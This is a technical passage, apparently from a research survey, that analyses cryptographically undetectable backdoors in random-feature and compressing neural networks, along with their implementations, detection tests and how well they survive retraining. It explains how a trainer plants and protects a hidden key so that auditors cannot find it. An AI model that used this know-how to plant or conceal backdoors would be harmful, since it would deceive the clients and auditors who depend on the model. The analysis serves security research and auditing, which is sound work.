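Padding may still be a practical obstacle in large networks. An auditor who tries every set of ten coordinates out of a million has about 3 × 10⁵³ sets to test, and lattice reduction on vectors with a million coordinates is infeasible. But nobody has proved that an auditor must use either method. For a fixed d, the number of sets is also polynomial in D, so a test that tries them all counts as fast under the definition of undetectability. A backdoor that kept d at ten while D grew would therefore not meet that definition.

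### One triggered input

The analysis so far, like the definition of undetectability, assumes that the auditor has only the model. That assumption can fail the first time someone uses the backdoor, because an auditor who finds both a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

The auditor can then confirm the suspicion beyond reasonable doubt by checking whether every first-layer vector has an inner product with the suspected key that lies within 0.001 of a half-integer. An honest vector passes this check with probability 0.002, so the probability that all the vectors in an honest network with 10,000 features pass is about 10⁻²⁶⁹⁹⁰.

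Nobody can forge this evidence against an honest trainer either. With 100 inputs, a grid with spacing 0.0001 contains fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰ vectors no longer than the key. The chance that even one of them passes a slightly looser version of the check on honest weights is negligible. Anyone who holds the key can therefore prove that the backdoor is there, although no fast test can find it without the key.

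The recovered difference doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service also corrected a small mistake in the application, so the difference is off by 0.3. The cosine test still gives −0.17, more than 20 standard errors from zero, and the auditor can then adjust the vector step by step until the average reaches −1.

Whoever extracts the key can also use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor without this weakness *non-replicable*. Their signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but it is hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. They left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They note that the standard guarantee for obfuscation is too weak to give white-box undetectability, so scrambling the program this way isn't guaranteed to achieve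 both.

Snoogle therefore takes a risk with every sale. A bank that keeps old applications may hold the refused version and the approved one in the same file.

### Why no fast certificate can vouch for an honest network

Some auditors would be content to know that small changes to an input can't flip the prediction, whether or not the network has a backdoor. Suppose a fast certifier takes a network and an input, and issues a certificate only if no input within distance R of it gets a different prediction, where R is at least the key's length, 2√d.

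In a backdoored network, every input with a sufficient margin has a neighbour at distance 2√d with the opposite prediction, so a certifier that makes no mistakes must refuse to certify it. The certifier must also refuse almost always on honest networks, even perfectly robust ones, because otherwise it would be a fast test for the backdoor. A certifier that makes some mistakes certifies backdoored networks about as often as honest ones, and its certificates for the backdoored networks are false.

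Training the output layer with a certifiably robust method doesn't solve this problem. The robustness guarantee covers only small changes to the list of m feature values that the layer receives. Reversing the sign of 10,000 features moves that list by a distance of about 141, even though the input moves by only 6.3.

The barrier applies to certificates that someone computes quickly from the finished model and the training data. It doesn't rule out evidence about how the trainer drew the random numbers, or certificates for distances shorter than the key. If honest networks aren't robust at distance 2√d, the barrier makes no difference to an auditor, because there would be no robustness at that distance to certify.

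The distance at which the barrier begins could be much smaller than 2√d. If LWE is hard even for algorithms that take almost exponential time, *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* implies that keys of length only slightly above √(log d) can remain hidden. Such keys would block fast certificates at almost any distance that grows with the dimension. The keys can't be much shorter, because the covariance test finds keys of length about √(log d) in polynomial time.

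## What an implementation measured

Collins and colleagues, a team from a US National Security Agency laboratory and Old Dominion University, built the cosine backdoor to find out whether planting it takes special cryptographic software. They needed only Python with numpy and scipy, two standard numerical libraries. After one repair, the key flipped more than 99% of predictions. Their experiments leave little doubt that the construction works, but provide much less evidence about whether anyone could detect it.

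### The set-up

The main experiment used a network with D = 64 inputs, a key on d = 10 of them and m = 1,200 cosine features. The team trained the output layer on 6,000 examples and compared the result with a clean model trained on the same data. The paper doesn't describe the data.

The implementation has two samplers for the planted weights. The first draws an honest vector, computes its inner product with the key, adds a little noise, and keeps the vector only if the result is within a tolerance τ of a half-integer. At τ = 0.1 it discards four vectors out of five. The second uses the exact recipe given earlier and discards nothing. Its formula agreed with the intended density to about 16 digits. Most of the experiments used the first sampler.

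The backdoored model classified 68.8% of inputs correctly, and the clean model 68.4%. Adding the true key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions, compared with 48.9% for a random false key.

The difference in accuracy is well within what chance could produce. The reported p-values imply about 3,000 held-out inputs, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. But both networks get almost a third of their inputs wrong, and without a description of the data it is hard to say whether a client would accept either of them.

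### Layers that were too thick

The 86.9% flip rate falls short of the near-certainty in the theorem, and Collins and colleagues traced this to how their program chose the layers' thickness, τ. The program set τ = d⁻ᵇ, using the smallest whole number b that kept stray inner products rarer than one in a million. This was b = 1, which gives τ = 0.1 for d = 10. The worst-case error in the score, 2π√m·τ, is then about 22, while a typical score is about 0.7, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this setting.

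The key worked as well as it did because most of the errors cancelled. Suppose the deviations η from the half-integers are independent of the output weights, and the scores follow a bell curve. The scores before and after activation then have correlation −c, where c is the average of cos(2πη), and the key flips a fraction

1 − arccos(c)/π

of the predictions. The first sampler spreads the deviations almost evenly between −τ and τ, which gives c = sin(2πτ)/(2πτ). The table compares this estimate with the rates that Collins and colleagues measured at b = 1.

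| Coordinates touched, d | Tolerance τ = 1/d | Estimated flip rate | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.773 | 0.738–0.754 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.885 | 0.828–0.869 (0.963 for m = 2,400) |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.942 | 0.921–0.930 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.971 | 0.963–0.968 |

Except for the network with 2,400 features, the measured rates are at most six points below the estimate. That network has the second-largest value of √m·τ in the sweep and one of the highest flip rates, although Collins and colleagues say that the flip rate rises steadily as √m·τ falls. The estimate doesn't depend on m, so it doesn't explain this exception either.

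The main setting appears three times in the paper, with flip rates of 0.869, 0.843 and 0.828. With about 3,000 test inputs, random sampling of the inputs would account for less than one percentage point of variation, so most of it must come from other differences between the runs. Differences of a few points between settings are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The team repaired the backdoor by requiring b = 3, which reduces τ to 0.001 for d = 10. The flip rate rose to 0.998 with the first sampler and 0.999 with the exact one, while false keys still flipped about half of the predictions. The repaired backdoor flipped at least 99.9% of predictions in each of the ten combinations of D, d and m that the team tried.

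Switching to the exact sampler would probably have fixed most of the problem without changing b. That sampler uses the smaller width β instead of τ. With β = 0.01, as in the main experiment, the same estimate gives a flip rate of 0.98. The exact sampler is also the only practical choice for thin layers. For d = 32 or more at b = 3, the first sampler would have to draw between ten million and a hundred million candidates to find 1,200 acceptable vectors.

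The original proof takes b above 10, which for 64 inputs means inner products within about 10⁻¹⁸ of a half-integer. Standard double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so ordinary numpy arrays couldn't store the weights precisely enough.

### Six tests with almost no chance of failing

Collins and colleagues then looked for statistical differences between the backdoored and clean models. Three tests examined the first-layer weights:

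- a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here that of the weights and the standard Gaussian;
- a Shapiro–Wilk test of normality;
- a count of eigenvalues outside the range expected of random matrices.

The other three tests used ordinary inputs to compare the models' score distributions, the share of inputs put in each class, and the shape of the margins. No test found a significant difference before or after the repair.

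This is weak evidence of undetectability, because almost any pancake distribution would pass the weight tests. The reported p-values match a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all 76,800 weights pooled together. In 54 of the 64 columns, the weights are drawn fresh from a Gaussian. In the other ten, the distribution of a single weight differs from a Gaussian by less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰, unless one coordinate accounts for most of the key's length. The eigenvalue count depends on the covariance matrix, which planting the backdoor leaves practically unchanged.

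The same three tests would also pass if the layers had zero thickness, and in that case a known polynomial-time algorithm finds the key.

When the cosine test from the previous section is aimed at the true key, by contrast, its average over the 1,200 first-layer vectors of the first network before the repair should be about −0.93, about 46 standard errors from the value for honest weights. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test along the key's direction would often miss such a layer, because its cumulative distribution differs from the Gaussian one by at most about 0.03, and with 1,200 vectors the test needs a gap of about 0.04.

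Collins and colleagues checked whether the behavioural tests were too weak by running them on two independently trained clean models. They argue that tests with enough power should have found some difference between the two, and report that none did. By their own reasoning, this result would suggest that the tests lack power. But comparing two clean models measures a test's false positive rate, not how often it detects a real backdoor.

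A better check would plant something that the tests should detect. For example, doubling the variance of the first-layer weights along one secret direction should produce a largest eigenvalue of about 2.1 at these dimensions, compared with about 1.5 for honest weights. If the eigenvalue count flagged the doubled-variance weights but not the pancakes, that would at least show that the test was working.

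### The sweep over key sizes

Across the ten settings, D ranged from 64 to 128, and the keys touched between 8% and 50% of the coordinates. Collins and colleagues expected detection to get easier as this share grew, but found no such trend. At b = 1, the smallest p-value was 0.120 for the weights and 0.076 for the models' behaviour.

The expectation seems to be backwards, because for a fixed D and layer thickness, a key on more coordinates has a stronger guarantee. A flat trend in tests that can't detect the layers neither confirms nor refutes the expectation.

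The repaired sweep raises a more serious problem, because a larger d also made the layers thinner. Under the team's selection rule, the exact sampler's layers are about d⁻⁴ thick, or 0.000006 for d = 20 and 0.000001 for d = 32. By the earlier rough estimate for lattice reduction, LLL should recover both keys from all 64 coordinates of the weights, while d = 10 is borderline. Yet the weights of the two 64-input networks with d = 20 and d = 32 passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with p-values of 0.918 and 0.313.

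Collins and colleagues chose these sizes for convenience and didn't compare them with any known threshold for hardness. They warn readers not to treat the sizes as cryptographically meaningful.

Bogdanov and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment on their own backdoor, which hides a vector that the first layer maps almost to zero. They used four algorithms to search for such vectors. In a layer with 100 inputs and 10 features, the planted vector's output had length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three simple algorithms got the length down only to 0.03. They ran the fourth, LLL, with up to 50 inputs. With 50 inputs and 15 features, it found the planted vector only when the cancellation was finer than about one part in 100,000.

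Their weights also passed a normality test in every row, even though Bogdanov and colleagues say that planted and honest weights can't be statistically close when the cancellation is this fine. So weights can pass a normality test even when their distribution is far from that of honest weights.

### What the team left untested

All six tests are fixed comparisons. Collins and colleagues leave adaptive auditors, who would choose each query to the model based on its earlier answers, to future work. They also didn't train the backdoored network further on new data or apply randomized smoothing, a defence that averages predictions over noisy copies of an input. Both experiments would need only modest additions to their code.

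They also point out that the key holder risks detection if a bank logs its inputs, because the bank might notice the same offset recurring across unrelated applications. They didn't estimate how many activations would expose the trainer.

### Other implementations

Eighteen months earlier, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, tested both constructions on the toy problem of deciding whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle. Van Harskamp made the planted cosine weights by drawing honest vectors and moving each along the key's direction to a half-integer layer. The results are averages over ten runs with 2,000 inputs.

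| Accuracy | Cosine features | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Backdoored model | 99.31% | 52.83% |
| Backdoored model, key added | 6.62% | 45.30% |
| Backdoored model, random noise added | 50.19% | 43.38% |

The cosine backdoor flipped at least 92.7% of predictions on a task that the network had learned almost perfectly, which makes up for the low accuracy in the later experiment. Van Harskamp ran no detection tests, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor is detectable. With two inputs, an auditor could see the layers by plotting the weights.

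The ReLU backdoor barely worked, and random noise lowered the accuracy slightly more than the key did. The honest ReLU model's accuracy of 54.62% is oddly low. This network can separate long inputs from short ones, so it should do well on a circle centred on the origin. Perhaps the circle was off-centre, or the training routine chose a poor threshold.

A third implementation, CryptoAILab's *CryptoBackdoor*, tries to detect triggered inputs. It is the code for a paper accepted at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. It runs the cosine backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on Covertype, a set of forest-cover records. Its detector flags any input whose largest coordinate exceeds a threshold, and the code measures how well this works when the data are scaled in different ways.

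The scaling matters because, with this kernel, the network can learn from its examples only if inputs lie close together. If 64 independent coordinates all vary equally and typical inputs are 0.5 apart, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The key shifts each coordinate it affects by about 2, or 45 standard deviations, so a simple range check would detect the change.

Scaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 would make the key far less conspicuous. But typical inputs would then be about 11 apart. The kernel is practically zero at that distance, so the network would learn almost nothing. Real data are less extreme than this example, because their coordinates are correlated and some inputs have close neighbours.

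None of the three implementations includes an attempt to recover the key from the cosine weights, and there seems to be no published attempt elsewhere. The obvious experiment would be to run LLL on the weights of the networks that Collins and colleagues built.

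## What the key adds to what anyone can do without it

A backdoor gives its owner power only if other people can't get the same result by ordinary means. In Collins and colleagues' experiments, a random false key flipped 48.9% of predictions, though the true key did better. Goldwasser and colleagues don't analyse what an attacker could do without the key, which Bogdanov and colleagues raise as an objection to the cosine construction.

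### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues compare the key holder with the best efficient outsider, who has the full model but not the key. They developed their measure for backdoors that produce pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. For a model M and a key z, the backdoor strength is

(smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can reach) / (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x).

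The outsider may choose any pair of inputs, while the key has to work on every input. A strength of 1,000 means that the worst pair found with the key is a thousand times closer together than the best pair the outsider can find. A backdoor is considered meaningful only if its strength is above 1. The outsider is limited to efficient algorithms, because with unlimited time anyone could find the key by exhaustive search and the strength could never exceed 1.

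They put the strength of the cosine backdoor below 1 and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. They give no derivation, and their formula doesn't apply directly, because the cosine key changes the output instead of preserving it. For flips, a natural counterpart is the length of the shortest change that someone without the key can use to flip a prediction, divided by the length of the key. By rough estimates, this ratio is far below 1.

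### How far the cosine key moves an input

The kernel exp(−2π²r²) has a length scale of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. The key moves each coordinate it touches by about 2. For d = 10, it moves the input by 6.3 in total, or 40 length scales. At that distance the kernel is about 10⁻³⁴³, so a triggered input is as unrelated to the original as any other distant point.

In an honest network, the scores at two inputs this far apart are almost unrelated, so a random shift as long as the key flips the prediction about half the time. Someone who can only query the model needs two tries on average to flip it, and has about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row.

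Shifts much shorter than the key's are enough to change the sign of the score. If the output weights are independent of the features, the score of a wide network behaves like a random Gaussian function of the input. Rice's formula then gives an average of two sign changes per unit of length along any straight line, and the shift made with the key crosses about 13 of them.

An outsider who has the weights can move the input in the direction in which the score changes fastest. This is the direction of the gradient, or its opposite:

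−2π Σᵢ wᵢ sin(2π(⟨gᵢ,x⟩ + bᵢ)) gᵢ

The output weights have total length 1 and the squared sine averages ½, so each of the gradient's D coordinates has a typical size of 2π/√2, or about 4.4. The whole gradient has length 4.4√D. A typical score is 1/√2, or about 0.7. Dividing the score by the gradient's length gives the step that brings the score to zero:

1/(2π√D)

For D = 64, this step has length 0.02, about 1/300 the length of the key, and a slightly longer step flips the prediction. An input whose score is three times the typical one needs a step three times as long. Calculating the step takes little more time than a few ordinary predictions. The calculation must also work on backdoored networks, since otherwise anyone could quickly detect the backdoor by checking whether the calculation fails.

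The key changes only d coordinates, so a fair comparison might limit the outsider to the same ones. The outsider's step is then 1/(2π√d), still much shorter than the key.

| Length of the change | D = 64, d = 10 | D = 1,000,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within which any classifier has adversarial examples, about √D | 8 | 1,000 |
| Key, 2√d | 6.3 | 20 |
| Gradient step on d coordinates, 1/(2π√d) | 0.05 | 0.016 |
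| Gradient step on all coordinates, 1/(2π√D) | 0.02 | 0.00016 |

Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison with √D is misleading because the theorems they cite give an upper bound on the change needed, not a lower bound. In this network, the bound grows with D while the change needed shrinks.

The outsider can also change the score by more than the key does. The key turns a score of s into −s, so a typical score of 0.7 becomes −0.7. By the same estimate, a gradient step of 0.16 turns a score of 0.7 into about −3.

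A backdoor is defined as non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't make an attacker noticeably more likely to produce a new adversarial example within the key's distance. If a gradient step almost always succeeds with the model alone, triggered inputs can't improve on it. Goldwasser and colleagues call the cosine backdoor highly replicable, but it would then count as non-replicable under a literal reading of the definition, because a copied key lets an observer do little that they couldn't already do.

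### How far the ReLU key raises the average

The ReLU network responds mainly to the length of the input, which anyone can change. In the earlier example with θ = 1 and λ = 2, the key raises the average feature from 0.40 to 1.20. But adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input increases the input's length from 1 to √5. This raises the average in an honest network to 0.89, which is also enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

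Someone without the key can change decisions by scaling the input only slightly. With 10,000 features, multiplying an input by 1.03 raises its average feature value by about twice the typical variation between inputs, which is enough to turn nearly all refusals into approvals if the threshold is in the middle of the range. Shrinking the input turns approvals into refusals, which the key can't do.

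A client could prevent this by rescaling every input to length 1 before it reaches the network. A random shift would then have practically no effect, while the key would still raise the average feature to 0.54. But the outsider could add a vector of length 2 that points along the mean of all the first-layer vectors. For D = m, this mean has length about 1, and the average feature after rescaling is about 1.0. Widening the network weakens this attack, but it also lowers the largest θ that the trainer can hide from the eigenvalue test by the same factor of √(D/m), so the outsider still does better than the key holder.

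The comparison is closer if the keyholder and the outsider may both change only the key's coordinates. With D = m = 10,000, θ at the largest value the hardness result allows, and ten coordinates, using the key raises the average by about 0.005 after rescaling, and the outsider's shift raises it by 0.014. With 100 coordinates, both raise it by about 0.05.

### What the key still offers

The key is convenient because it works on every input with a sufficient margin and takes one addition to use. A customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service doesn't need the model or any technical skill. An outsider without the model can't compute a gradient, and trial and error won't work well either if the bank limits how often people may apply.

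Snoogle trained the network and can keep a copy, so it could calculate a separate small change to each customer's input without planting a backdoor. The backdoor saves it this calculation, but every customer who buys the service then learns the secret.

The key would matter most in a network that resisted ordinary adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that random-feature networks may be more robust than conventionally trained networks, and cite De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2021) as evidence. The estimates so far for cosine features don't settle this, because they treat the output weights as independent of the features, while training makes the weights depend on them. A robust training method might produce weights that make the score change slowly around each input.

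There is a limit to what any choice of output weights can achieve, because all the features oscillate quickly. A first-layer vector with 64 coordinates has a length of about 8, so moving the input by 1/16 in its direction reverses the feature's sign. Now shift an input by a random vector of length r. Averaged over such shifts, each feature shrinks by a factor of about exp(−2π²r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score is therefore at most about

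√(m/2) · exp(−2π²r²),

for any output weights of length 1. Individual scores still vary around this average by about 0.7, because the features respond to the shift in almost unrelated ways. The average becomes smaller than this variation once r exceeds about

√(ln m)/(2π),

which is 0.4 for 1,200 features and 0.6 for a million. A little beyond that distance, a random shift flips the prediction about half the time, however the trainer fitted the output layer. For a network with 64 inputs to be robust at the key's distance of 6.3, it would need more than 10⁵⁰ features.

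It therefore seems that no honest cosine network of practical size is robust at the key's distance. If so, the backdoor rules out only robustness certificates that could not be issued for any honest network. Shorter keys would help little, because a key must have length at least about √(log d) to go undetected by the covariance test, and the greatest distance at which an honest network can be robust also grows only like the square root of a logarithm. The range of key lengths that are long enough to avoid detection and short enough for an honest network to be robust at that distance is therefore very narrow.

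The argument assumes that an attacker can submit any vector of real numbers. Restricting inputs to whole numbers wouldn't make the network robust, because changing a single coordinate by 1 would still flip about half of the predictions.

### A compressing first layer with a provably strong key

Bogdanov and colleagues built a different backdoor and proved that its key is strong. Their model multiplies an input with D coordinates by a Gaussian matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than D. Further trained layers then process the m results. The cosine construction needs more features than input coordinates, so this result doesn't repair it.

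The dishonest trainer plants the key as follows:

1. Draw a key z with D entries, each +1 or −1 at random.
2. For each row of A, draw a target number from a Gaussian with standard deviation √D, restricted to values between −κ√D and κ√D for a very small κ.
3. Draw the row from the standard Gaussian distribution, conditional on its inner product with z being equal to the target.

Az is then almost zero, so x and x + z are nearly the same after the first layer. If the later layers don't magnify small differences too much, their outputs are also nearly the same.

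Even an auditor with unlimited time can't reliably detect this backdoor, because honestly sampled matrices have such keys too. If κ is about 2^(−D/m), a typical Gaussian matrix maps at least one of the 2ᴰ vectors with entries ±1 this close to zero. Finding a key therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it, although it would in a cosine network.

The planted matrices don't have exactly the Gaussian distribution, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices with many keys, in direct proportion to the number of keys. Most of the proof that planting is hard to detect shows that this number varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than D.

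The keys in an honest matrix are hard to find. Known fast algorithms find them only for κ of about √(m/D) or more, while the planted key achieves 2^(−D/m). With D = 10,000 and m = 100, these values are 0.1 and about 10⁻³⁰. Earlier work by Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, among others, shows that closing most of this gap would give a fast algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

Bogdanov and colleagues need two restrictions to extend this hardness to the whole network. First, inputs must consist of whole numbers from a bounded range, because over the real numbers anyone could solve Az = 0 by linear algebra and get a perfect collision. Second, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that two final outputs can be close only if the first layer's outputs for those inputs were already close. This excludes ordinary ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0. The network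 instead uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant.

Under these restrictions the strength is at least about

2^(D/m) / (β√(Dm)),

where β is the ratio between the most and the least that the later layers can stretch a distance. (The printed proof drops a factor of √D from the key's bound and gives away the same factor in the outsider's, so the final formula is correct.) For D = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷/β. Each leaky ReLU layer with the usual constant of 0.01 can multiply β by 100, so a network with a few such layers would still have an enormously strong backdoor.

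### The demonstration on pictures of clothing

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the first layer compresses to 256 numbers. The later layers can't compress further, so the network outputs an embedding (a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists) rather than ten class scores. A linear classifier applied to the embedding was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

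They then added an enlarged copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. This moved the picture's embedding much less than the distance between it and the embedding of another randomly chosen boot. To keep the altered pixels within the allowed range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 86.5%.

The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. With D = 784 and m = 256, 2^(D/m) is only about 8, while √(Dm) is 448. The matrix also isn't well hidden statistically, since an auditor who sums the squares of the first-layer weights gets an advantage of about 0.16 from a single network.

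A smaller κ makes the key much stronger but makes planted matrices less statistically close to honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests may still fail to tell the two apart, but they leave this question open, along with how large the statistical distance is for specific network sizes.

This backdoor wouldn't help Snoogle's profile-cleaning service, because it keeps the output the same and so can't turn a refusal into an approval. It could instead make a recognition system treat two different inputs as a match. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by comparing the model's outputs on z and on the all-zero input. Revealing z would also let others use it, so a trainer who wanted to prove authorship more than once would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the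 trainer knows z without revealing it.

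## How far the result depends on the training algorithm

The theorems cover networks whose first layer keeps its initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in practice, random weights are usually only the starting point for gradient descent, which adjusts every layer in small steps that reduce the error. The guarantee that no fast test detects the planted weights holds under almost any change to the training algorithm, but the guarantee that the key flips the prediction is much easier to break.

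### Hiding survives any later processing

Suppose a bank starts from the first layer and runs a million steps of gradient descent on all the weights. The reduction behind the hiding proofs still applies, because running these steps requires neither the key nor knowledge of where the vectors came from. It applies even if the auditor sees every intermediate version of the network, because the training procedure could output them all.

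In the compressing network of Bogdanov and colleagues, likewise, the first layer has to stay frozen only so that the key keeps its power.

Backdoored weights have to be compared with honest weights that went through the same processing, because a trained first layer no longer looks like fresh Gaussian samples, whether or not it has a backdoor.

### A different output layer

The bank can fit the output weights by any linear method, robust or not, and the cosine key will still work on inputs with enough margin.

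However, a constant term changes the key's effect. The original construction has none, but most software for linear classifiers adds one by default. If the score s includes a constant c, the key changes s to 2c − s. Suppose the bank refuses most applications and c = −0.5. An application with a score of −1.2 moves to 0.2 and is approved, but one with a score of −0.8 moves only to −0.2 and is still refused. With this constant, the key reverses a refusal only if the original score was below −1, so it fails for applications that were narrowly refused.

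Adding more trained layers on top of the cosine features weakens the backdoor more. The key still flips the sign of every number these layers receive, but flipping the signs of the inputs to a stack of ReLU layers doesn't usually flip the sign of the output. The prediction may or may not change, and the key holder can't tell which without running the model.

The key in Choi and Wu's lecture notes, which preserves the features instead of reversing them, doesn't have this problem unless the later layers greatly magnify small differences.

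### Dropping features or weights

A client might draw many features and keep only the most useful ones. The backdoor remains undetectable because the selection doesn't use the key. The key still works because it flips the sign of each remaining feature.

Pruning individual first-layer weights is different because it changes the inner products with the key. For a key of length 6.3 on ten coordinates, setting all weights between −0.1 and 0.1 to zero removes only 8% of them but shifts the inner products by about 0.1 on average. By the rough estimate used for the implementation, the flip rate falls to about 80%. Removing the smaller half of the weights shifts the inner products by more than a full turn, and the key works no better than a random vector.

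### Training the first layer

If a first-layer vector moves by t along the key's direction, its inner product with the key changes by 2√d · t. Moving the vector by 1/(8√d) therefore shifts the feature by a quarter of a period at the triggered input. The feature's new value is unrelated to its old one, so it no longer helps to flip the score. For d = 10, this movement is 0.04, while the vector's component along the key is typically about 1.

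The table shows the estimated flip rate for d = 10 if the movements follow a bell curve and are independent of the output weights.

| Typical movement along the key | Typical error in the inner product | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.016 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 59% |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 50% |

How far training moves the weights depends mainly on the width. The gradient of the score with respect to the vector gᵢ is

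−2πwᵢ · sin(2π(⟨gᵢ,x⟩ + bᵢ)) · x.

The output weight wᵢ is about 1/√m in size. In a wide network, the effects of many vectors on the score add up, so each vector needs to move only a little to change it. Theorists call this lazy training.

Suppose training has to change the score by a typical amount, 0.7, on each of n examples, and the examples are too far apart for one adjustment to serve several of them. The smallest change to the first layer that achieves this moves each vector by about √(n/m)/(2π‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the typical length of an input. If the movement is spread evenly over all D directions, the inner products with the key are then off by about

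√(d/D) · √(n/m) / (π‖x‖).

For D = 64, d = 10 and inputs of length 0.35, the error is 0.36·√(n/m). With the 1,200 features and 6,000 examples that Collins and colleagues used, it would be about 0.8 and the key would be useless. With 12,000 features the error would be 0.25, and the key would need about 300,000 features to flip 90% of predictions. A light correction, such as changing the score around a single point, does much less harm. In the 1,200-feature network it produces an error of only 0.01, and the key should still flip about 98% of predictions.

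The error is smaller in large networks with sparse keys. For a million inputs and a key on 100 of them, it is about 0.02 even with five examples per feature. The theorem's width rule also helps the trainer, because it makes m larger than D.

These figures are for the smallest movement that fits the data. Gradient descent with large steps can move the weights further, and real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Some training set-ups also scale the weights so that the first layer moves by a similar amount at any network width, which is meant to let the features adapt to the data. The key would probably not survive this kind of training. There seems to be no published measurement for the cosine backdoor to check the estimate against.

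A dishonest trainer could also use the gradient formula to protect the key. Every update to gᵢ is a multiple of a training input, so if all the inputs are zero at the key's coordinates, gradient descent never changes the weights there, and the key works as well after training as before. Snoogle could place the key on fields of the application form that customers almost never fill in. The backdoor would stay hidden because the choice of fields depends only on the data, but a bank that checked for unusual entries would notice a triggered input at once.

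Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, changes the vectors even without data. Shrinking the first layer by a total of 4% produces an error of 0.25 for d = 10. A key holder who knows about the shrinkage can easily correct for it by lengthening the key by the same factor, which restores the half-integers. Training the phases does no harm, because the inner products don't depend on them.

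The ReLU backdoor, by contrast, relies on the variance of the weights along the key, which hardly changes if each vector moves by 0.04. But ordinary training gives the output layer weights of both signs, which alone disables this backdoor.

### What remains open about persistence

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero at its weights, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Their signature-based backdoor usually has this property. On an input without a valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures still outputs "invalid" after a small change to its weights, so gradient descent does not change them.

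They also prove that any network of threshold units can be made persistent without changing what it computes:

1. Place three copies of the network side by side.
2. Add a final unit that outputs the majority vote of the three.

Changing any single weight in the copies affects at most one of the three votes, which leaves the majority unchanged. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't alter the majority either, so every partial derivative is zero.

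This is less alarming than it sounds, because most small changes to a threshold unit's weights don't affect its output anyway. That is why people don't train such networks by gradient descent. A client who tried it would notice that further training had no effect, and anyone who looked at the weights would see three identical copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors are persistent. They say a natural target would be a backdoor planted in the random starting weights that survives repeated gradient descent. The case where inputs are zero at the key's coordinates meets this description, but it covers only data of that kind.

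### Features that are not independent Gaussian vectors

Goldwasser and colleagues speculate that their method will also work for other feature distributions and activation functions. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends beyond Gaussian matrices, but leave the question open. Some kinds of features are much harder to handle than others.

*Orthogonal features* come in blocks of D vectors at right angles to each other, which often approximate the kernel better than independent vectors do. Independently drawn pancake vectors would be easy to spot because they aren't at right angles. If honest training draws Gaussian vectors and then makes them orthogonal, a trainer can start from planted vectors instead and the result stays hidden, but orthogonalizing moves the vectors so far that it destroys the pancake layers.

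The trainer could instead choose the orthogonal block to fit the key. The squares of the key's components along D perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, 4d. The trainer would pick half-integers and vector lengths that satisfy this equation, then draw a random rotation consistent with them. The key would work, but there would be no proof that it is hidden, because CLWE supplies independent vectors and there is no obvious way to make them orthogonal without losing the layers.

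*Structured features* save time and memory by using few random numbers. One common design multiplies fixed matrices by three lists of D random signs to get D vectors, or three random bits per vector. A rough count suggests that this is too few for an accurate backdoor. An inner product falls within 0.001 of a half-integer about once in 500 tries, so each vector needs about nine bits of freedom. For 10,000 vectors with 128 coordinates, the trainer needs about 90,000 bits. The signs provide 30,000, and the free choice of key adds about 2,000.

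A cruder backdoor might exist, with inner products within about 0.06 of a half-integer, and it would flip about 93% of predictions. The trainer would still have to find the right signs, and there is no known shortcut for that.

*Quasi-random features* come from a fixed sequence designed to cover space evenly, sometimes with one random shift for the whole set. A client can recompute the sequence and compare it with the network's features, so the trainer has almost nothing to tamper with.

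*Features fixed in advance*, such as a published table of first-layer vectors, also leave the trainer no choice. But whoever compiled the table could have planted a backdoor in it. Every network built from the table would then have the same backdoor, and no fast test could expose it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a precedent from cryptography, the random number generator Dual EC DRBG, which was part of a US standard. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret for predicting its output.

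### Why a proof of correct training is not enough

A cryptographic proof of correct training shows that the agreed algorithm produces the delivered network from the agreed data and a particular list of random numbers. A bank can check this proof with far less work than repeating the training. However, Snoogle can give a valid proof even if it has planted a backdoor in the list, because the algorithm accepts any list.

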